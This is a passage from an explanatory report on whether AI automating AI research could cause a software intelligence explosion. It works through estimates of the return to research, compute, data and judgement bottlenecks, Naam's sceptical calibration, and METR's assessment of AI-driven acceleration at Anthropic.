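Suppose also that the company buys no more chips, so that C stays constant. Growth then speeds up as the algorithms improve exactly when λ is greater than β, which means the return to research is above 1. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with paper-writing AI researchers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very capable AI.) In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes more papers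 than the last in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of papers needed rises by only half each time while the number of researchers doubles. The return to research is about 0.63 in the case that fades and 1.7 in the case that accelerates.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Davidson and his co-authors use it for the return to research, while Ord uses it for the exponent on A when AI does the research, which is 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, and both are above 1 when progress accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Davidson's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.5.

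### Ten doublings

Small differences in the return make a large difference to the timetable. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Since λ is 1, β is just one divided by the return, and the factor is

q = 2^(1/return − 1).

For a return of 2, q is 2^(−1/2), or about 0.707, and the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months and so on. Ten of them, which make the algorithms 1,024 times as efficient, take

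6 × (1 + q + q² + … + q⁹) = 6 × (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q) = 6 × 0.969/0.293 ≈ 20 months.

The same calculation for other returns gives:

| Return to research | q | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.346 | 8.1 months | 87 months | 321 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.891 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.707 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

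The thousandfold gain takes nearly 27 years at a return of 0.7 and just over three years at 1.2. At a return of 2, the ten doublings after the thousandfold gain would take less than three weeks.

The return determines whether progress speeds up, and λ affects how sharply. If the return is 2 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the ten doublings take 31 months instead of 20, because extra researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

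Progress that fades can still be fast for a while. Forethought gives an example with a return of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from better software and more chips together. This progress would also start from AI that can already do all of AI research, so a "fizzle" could be quite alarming.

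### Estimates of the return

No one can yet measure the return for AI systems doing research on their own, so the estimates come from the record of human research. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson define the return as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Their best data come from Epoch AI's study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a return of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

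Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch had not published a figure for language models, but a preliminary internal analysis suggested that their return was at least as high as that for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. Better scaffolds and post-training multiply the gains from better training, and the historical figures largely leave out new AI capabilities. Allowing for both, they guessed that the return is currently between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, which may explain part of their success. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips. They concluded that an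 explosion driven by software alone was "at least decently likely".

A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both a quick fade and a violent acceleration. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to narrow it down to a central estimate. They started from Epoch's 1.4 and made five adjustments:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because better training makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper.
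- They raised it to 4 for improvements in post-training.
- They lowered it to 3 because the stock of chips for experiments would stay fixed.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because OpenAI, which measured image recognition at a fixed level of performance, had found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine.
- They lowered it to 1.2 because they expected the easier ideas to run out by 2030.

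Together, the adjustments leave the estimate close to where it began, but nearly every one is large enough to matter on its own. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would fade. Leaving out OpenAI's slower figure would raise the estimate to about 2.1.

Davidson and Houlden account for the uncertainty with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of their median to three times it. This gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress initially accelerates once AI has taken over the research. That figure follows directly from the range they chose, so it is best read as a summary of their judgement. With a range this wide, it's hard to be confident that the return is above or below 1.

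### The size of the jump

Handing research over to AI would speed it up at once, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies labour by 900 but speeds up software progress by a factor of only 15. They assume that labour drives half of progress and computing power for experiments drives the other half, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, because they duplicate some work (λ = 0.6).

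Davidson and Houlden converted the results of surveys of AI researchers to the same terms, which gave speed-up factors from 10 to 28. They chose a lower median estimate of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

Davidson and Houlden's model also includes a ceiling on how far software can improve. As a toy calculation, they suppose that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and that a company would use about 10^28 to train the first AI that can do all of its research. Matching human efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They also list ways to learn better than people do, such as using better teaching material, and guess how much each could add. Their total is between six and sixteen factors of ten, an estimate they say involves a fair amount of guesswork. In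 the model, the return falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling.

They then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They found about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and about a 40 per cent chance that three years of progress would take four months or less. At least ten years of progress fitted into one year in about 20 per cent of cases. They think 30 years of progress in a year would require a major change in how AI works, or an extremely high ceiling. They advise taking no more than the first digit of these numbers seriously.

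For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT. The model holds the stock of chips constant and assumes that recent progress came half from chips and half from software. So three years of overall progress within a year would require six years' worth of software progress in that year. If chips also kept improving, progress would be faster.

Davidson and Houlden's central case assumes that software has recently been doubling every three months, measured by how much extra AI labour each improvement is worth. An eightfold jump in pace cuts that to 11 days. If the pace then stayed constant, there would be 32 doublings in the first year. With all inputs at their medians, the model gives about 26. The doublings get slightly shorter at first, then start to lengthen after seven or eight, when the return falls below 1. So in the central case nearly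 all of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mostly keeps it going for longer. A sceptic who denies that AI research would feed on itself still has to explain why the initial jump would be small.

Even a jump that later fades could produce a very large research force. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, might do. Under that estimate, 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would become 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden equate the millionfold increase with six years of overall progress at recent rates. Their median case falls well short of that in the first year, with a little over three years' worth of progress.

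### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

At a return of 2, the doublings in the table get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 20.5 months. A graph of efficiency would approach a vertical line, or asymptote, at that date. Such a model, like Solomonoff's, might fit part of the rise even if nobody believes efficiency would become infinite. But Ord argues that an asymptote is much harder to produce, even in theory, than it appears from the equations.

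Part of the problem is the choice of equation. Jones's equation raises A to a power, and with equations of that kind, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Other equations don't behave this way. If dA/dt = f(A), the time it takes A to reach infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity.

A reaches infinity in a finite time if f(A) = A², but never does if f(A) = A log(A), even though it still eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord suggests the second case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn from each other, so that each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. He says this case would be a minor point if improvement were continuous, because so few equations fall between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

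Improvement comes in steps, however, because a company has to train each successor before it can help with the next one. Let T_n be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and let ΔA_n be the gain from that trip. Ord proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … adds up to infinity.

A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so infinitely many generations must occur before the date of the asymptote. This is only possible if the generation times have a finite sum, which requires them to shrink towards zero. Conversely, if their sum is finite and the gains add up without limit, A passes every finite level before that date.

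However much each round of self-improvement adds, capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Suppose they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Capability then remains finite on every date, even if it grows by an enormous and rising factor each round. In Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster computers, each round takes half as long as the one before, and all of them fit into four years. Capability would then have a vertical asymptote at four years even if each round added the same fixed amount.

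This bears on Eth and Davidson's argument, in their Forethought report, that long training runs needn't stop an explosion. They suggest that if each run is "somewhat faster than the last", the runs could eventually approach zero length. In the example with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, the runs do shorten towards zero, but they never produce an asymptote. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that a company could make generation times arbitrarily short.

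Growth could still be extremely fast even if there were a minimum time per generation. If that minimum were a week and each generation doubled capability, a year could contain 52 doublings, a gain of more than a quadrillionfold. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. When Davidson and Houlden modelled a company that used some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, their results changed by at most two percentage points. Ord's theorem therefore casts doubt on predictions of infinite growth without giving much reason to expect a slow take-off.

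He sketches a sequence he finds plausible. AI progress starts as exponential growth, at a pace that human researchers set. As AI does more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't fall further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as the systems run out of room to improve.

It would be hard to tell from inside this process where it was heading. If capability grew by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months, Jones's equation would suggest an asymptote. But if growth rates kept rising in that pattern, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. A measured return above 1 is some evidence of an explosion, but the return could fall later, and if it is close to 1, a small measurement error could reverse the forecast. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies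 to report their generation times, since measuring the gains alone won't show where the process is heading.

He also worries about what A measures. In Jones's equation with AI labour, better algorithms give a company more researchers without making any of them more intelligent, so he prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he points out that unlimited computing might not make a system good at work whose quality no program can check. And some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite once its accuracy on a set of tasks reaches 100 per cent.

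### Whether the present loop sustains itself

The estimates so far assume a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating while people are still part of it. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

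They express their answer in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If one per cent more fertiliser produces half a per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.5. In Jones's equation, λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of researchers.

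A loop has *self-sustaining acceleration* if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this requires

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

The three factors measure the successive effects of a one per cent improvement in algorithms. The improvement makes AI somewhat more capable, more capable AI adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms again. If the original one per cent leads to more than one per cent of further improvement, the acceleration sustains itself. In the simple model where AI does all the work and labour equals compute times efficiency, one per cent better algorithms provide one per cent more labour. The condition is then that the return to research is above 1,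 because the other two factors multiply to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and computing power for experiments. They take efficiency to have been tripling every year and estimate that effort was also roughly tripling, so the return is 1.

One analysis defines capability as e^ECI, where ECI is the score on Epoch's capabilities index, so each extra point multiplies capability by e, or about 2.7. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by the same factor. If better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5.

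The third factor is the effect of capability on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would need to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one index point takes about 15 per cent better algorithms, and with a return of 1, those take about 15 per cent more research effort. A model that scores one point higher therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate the company would cross the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

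The authors then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the effect grew from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. This 9 per cent gain is below the threshold. To average 15 per cent, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

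Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and making engineers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. For both reasons, the true average is probably lower than 9 per cent, which favours the sceptics.

But this figure is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the effect has been growing. If the engineers had gone from twice to four times their original productivity over just the last four points, the increase would be 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold, yet the average over the whole period would be the same. The calculation therefore describes the period since early 2025 better than it describes the latest models.

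The threshold is uncertain too. The authors also cite an estimate that efficiency has been improving tenfold a year when all kinds of algorithmic progress are counted. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below their own estimate of 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the gap between the 9 per cent estimate and the 15 per cent threshold is weak evidence that the loop isn't sustaining itself, and it doesn't show that the loop is far from doing so.

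The calibration also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns a company more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips make the next system better. Adding this loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the broader economic effects to be slower. A shortage of computing power for experiments could make acceleration harder to reach, as could AI that improves mainly at narrow tasks with checkable answers.

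AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like a randomised trial to estimate the effect of capability on research effort by measuring how much more researchers get done with a more capable model.

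## What could slow the loop

In most of the calculations so far, AI labour grows while chips and other inputs stay fixed. More labour may speed research up very little if the research also needs an input that AI can't replace. Such a *bottleneck* limits the speed of the whole loop. The main candidates are computing power for experiments, the time it takes to train a model, data, human judgement about what to try, and the supply of chips and electricity.

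### Computing power for experiments

Experiments use a large part of an AI company's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of released models. If OpenAI had suddenly gained a hundred times as many researchers, it would still have had the same chips to test their ideas on.

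How much that matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if it can't, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula, giving labour L and experimental compute K equal weight, is

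research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and then labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, s is ½, and research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and effort becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. The table adds the two limiting cases and a much larger increase in labour:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
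|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, increasing labour from a hundred times its starting level to a million times adds only about one per cent to effort. But the cap of 2 on effort comes from giving labour and compute equal weight. If compute had a weight of one tenth, effort could rise almost tenfold before levelling off at the same σ. So even if labour and compute are complements, a company could get a very large speed-up before compute became the limit. Davidson and Houlden in effect use a σ of 1 when they estimate the initial jump.

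Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects a feedback loop in which only algorithms improve. In Jones's notation, if σ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up when λ is greater than β, as in a model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight on labour has to be greater than β, so with equal weights λ has to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, growth keeps speeding up only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Even a constant number of human researchers would then eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

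Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 yearly observations cover headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by buying much more of it per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

When they measured compute as an amount of arithmetic, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments nearly perfect complements.

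An invented company shows how the same records can give opposite answers. Over several years, its staff grows tenfold at constant pay, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and its research compute and largest training run both grow a thousandfold. Compute per researcher has grown 100-fold after a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute, so σ for compute is log 100 / log 10, or 2. But a full-scale experiment now takes a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company can run only a tenth as many per researcher, so σ for full-scale experiments is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

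The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data can't show whether they can. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would do no harm. The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, if compute prices are calculated differently.

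Believers expect AI systems that do research to learn more from each experiment by choosing and designing experiments better. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can judge an idea at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand times as many tests. That multiplier stays constant and the bottleneck remains if AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small tests, but if AI keeps getting better at it, the same chips can run a growing number of useful experiments.

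In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the existing data are too weak and the models too crude to resolve the dispute, and that targeted experiments would help more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

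### Training runs

A company still has to train each new model, which sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Better algorithms can shorten training. If efficiency rises fourfold, a three-month run takes about three weeks to reach the same capability. But whatever part of that gain the company uses to shorten the run can't also make the model more capable. Engineers can partly avoid the delay by improving post-training and scaffolds, which doesn't require repeating the pretraining.

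Better algorithms may also pay off only in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative,

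C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either rule. Suppose AI researchers then raise A to 10,000 while T stays fixed. The usual rule gives a capability of 1,000,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000. The automated researchers would have achieved nothing until the company got more chips.

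Cunningham and colleagues point out another explanation for Gundlach's result. Companies may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became the limiting factor, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they already had. It is unclear how many such algorithms are left to find.

### Data

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that training data is much easier to generate for some tasks than for others. An AI can write its own mathematics problems, or practise in a virtual environment that awards points like a video game. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training this way. But few programs could check a plan for running a company, and the real results might take years.

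To learn such tasks from the examples that exist, AI would need better *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn a lot from a little data. According to Transformer, this will probably take new methods. The optimists it describes want to automate AI research first, because coding data are easy to generate and the experts are close at hand. The automated researchers would then develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's, so AI would need only a small amount of human data and real-world testing to learn a new field. People show that learning from far less data is possible, but that doesn't mean automated researchers would work out how within months.

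Researchers also disagree about how much data has contributed to past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, including better filtering of text and heavy spending on post-training material. The filtering looks like a one-time gain, but AI may be able to produce more of the post-training material. They also cite a study by Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further. If that is right, data needn't become a bottleneck.

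### Judgement about what to try

If only people can choose good experiments, their time becomes the bottleneck however fast AI does the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes ten days, and people spend one of them deciding what to try. AI that did the other nine days' work instantly would make the project ten times as fast, and no further improvement in its coding would help. If people were needed for only one day in a hundred, the project could run at most a hundred times as fast.

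*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology lets a given amount of compute do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. Because the tasks are complements, running more copies of an AI doesn't help much if they all have to wait for the same human step. A fast take-off therefore depends heavily on how quickly the human share shrinks.

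Evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both execution and "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists other jobs humans do besides choosing experiments, including turning small prototypes into full-scale systems, finding new sources of data and checking that a trained model is safe, and adds that some are harder to automate than others.

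The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will learn to do every part of AI research. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith reports that Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to famous unsolved problems in about three years. Patel says that progress in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and that AI can check its answers in both. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

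This comparison works best for ideas that take little compute to test. A modest computer can check a proof, but training a very large model may be the only way to be sure that a new architecture suits models of that size. Good judgement about which ideas to test saves compute. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs a tenth as many experiments per success as one whose ideas work one time in a hundred. AI with better judgement than people would therefore ease the shortage of experiments too, while AI with worse judgement would use up the available chips faster.

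### Chips and power

More chips would ease the shortages of compute for both experiments and training. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate it would grow by about 80 per cent during a six-month take-off, which would be little help to a company whose AI labour had grown a hundredfold.

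Cunningham and colleagues mention that growth could also slow because of limits on electricity and capital, or because the economy might not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever-larger investments. Political opposition is another obstacle. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI would remove these limits. A chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and if it could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips, and AI companies would use hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed up production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a more formal version of the argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*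 (2026). In their model, advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Together these effects can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The earnings would probably fall as AI workers became plentiful, but even much lower earnings could justify a lot of construction. The bigger problem is that factories and power stations take years to build. AI might shorten that considerably, but probably not to the few weeks needed to matter in a take-off lasting months. The hardware loop therefore supports the case for explosive growth over several years better than the case for foom.

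### Narrow progress and growth spurts

AI could also overcome the bottlenecks in AI research and still progress slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the systems got hardly any better at managing a hospital, perhaps because there was too little data on how to do it well.

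Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. On its own, this would fall short of foom. But narrow progress might become broad if a system that was only good at optimising algorithms found a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use.

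Progress may be uneven within AI research as well. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. If it halves the time that process takes every month, the total falls from 100 hours to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. Efficiency rises by 33 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third. The total can never fall below 50 hours, so efficiency can't double unless AI starts to improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speed-up a growth spurt.

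Rapid improvement can also end because an algorithm is already close to its limit. Engineers write small programs, called kernels, that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If the kernels run at 50 per cent efficiency, even perfect ones would be only twice as fast. AI agents may be particularly good at writing kernels because they can immediately test whether a new one is faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to speed up the design of new architectures less, since ideas there take more resources to check. AI might therefore help most with work that has the least room for improvement.

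While a spurt lasts, it could look much like the beginning of an explosion. To tell the difference, an observer would have to know which algorithms AI was improving and how far each was from its limit. A series of spurts could also add up to a long acceleration if AI moved on to the next component each time one reached its limit. METR (2026), summarising the work of Cunningham and colleagues, lists these effects and the bottlenecks as reasons an acceleration might fade, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

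### Naam's estimate

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam is more confident that today's loop is too weak. In a guest post on Smith's blog in September 2026, he estimated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress, says AI is already superhuman in some fields where results are easy to check, and thinks it will eventually improve itself without human help. But he doubts this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

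Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how its models do on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. From benchmark scores, he calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80 per cent of the time on coding tasks of about four hours, which are 16 times as long.

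The gap is striking, but it's hard to know how much of it reflects a limit on AI. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. A researcher may step in because it's quicker than waiting, and the task then counts as one the model couldn't finish alone. If researchers give better models messier work, the success rate could also stay flat while the models improve.

Naam also notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them. Extra AI labour may achieve little, or OpenAI may be short of chips to run experiments. The figures also don't measure whether the experiments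 got better.

Naam's five-to-tenfold shortfall is much larger than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. They estimate a productivity gain of 9 per cent per index point, against a threshold of 15 per cent, so the loop would have to become less than twice as strong to reach the threshold. But their estimate relies on the doubtful report that Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive. If the true gain was only 1.3 to 1.6 times, their formula would give a shortfall as large as Naam's.

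That assumption has some support from a METR survey, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for someone who distrusts the fourfold figure, but it's sensitive to the other inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same productivity gains would leave the loop about 2.4 to 4.8 times too weak.

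In October, Naam repeated the estimate in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, where he called it a "tentative calibration" and also considered swarms of AI agents working in parallel. He argues that adding agents can speed up many jobs but does much less to help a team solve harder problems. In the clearest evidence he found from larger teams, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds at most a fixed gain. Returns that weak can't sustain the loop if each further doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research.

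This has some independent support. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests in which a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team with the same computing budget. The Stanford researchers think teams lose information each time one agent passes work to another. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, likewise predicts that waste and repetition will grow as companies add agents and compute. But the Stanford tests covered only text-based reasoning, and teams did better when much of the input was corrupted.

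Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more optimistic about swarms. OpenAI now trains some models to communicate and cooperate with other agents, and it announced in September that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Naam replies that we can't tell from the size of the swarm how much the additional agents contributed. Finding out would require running the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents.

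Naam doesn't appear to have revised his figure since, and Smith's November summary of the debate repeats the September argument unchanged. But by then METR had reported from inside Anthropic that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration there. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people shortened their forecasts in response.

METR's report is evidence against Naam's claim that progress hasn't accelerated, but it doesn't refute his claim that the loop can't sustain itself. If a one per cent improvement leads to another 0.2 per cent, that to another 0.04, and so on, the total comes to 1.25 per cent and the process stops. If each improvement instead leads to another 0.56 times as large, as the fourfold productivity figure implies, the total is about 2.3 per cent. AI could therefore more than double the effect of outside improvements while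 the loop still depended on people and chips to keep going.

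## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The assessment covers only one company, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence for it.

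### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and went through the company's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

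METR also saw results for models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. Companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, so public releases are outdated evidence of how fast a company is progressing.

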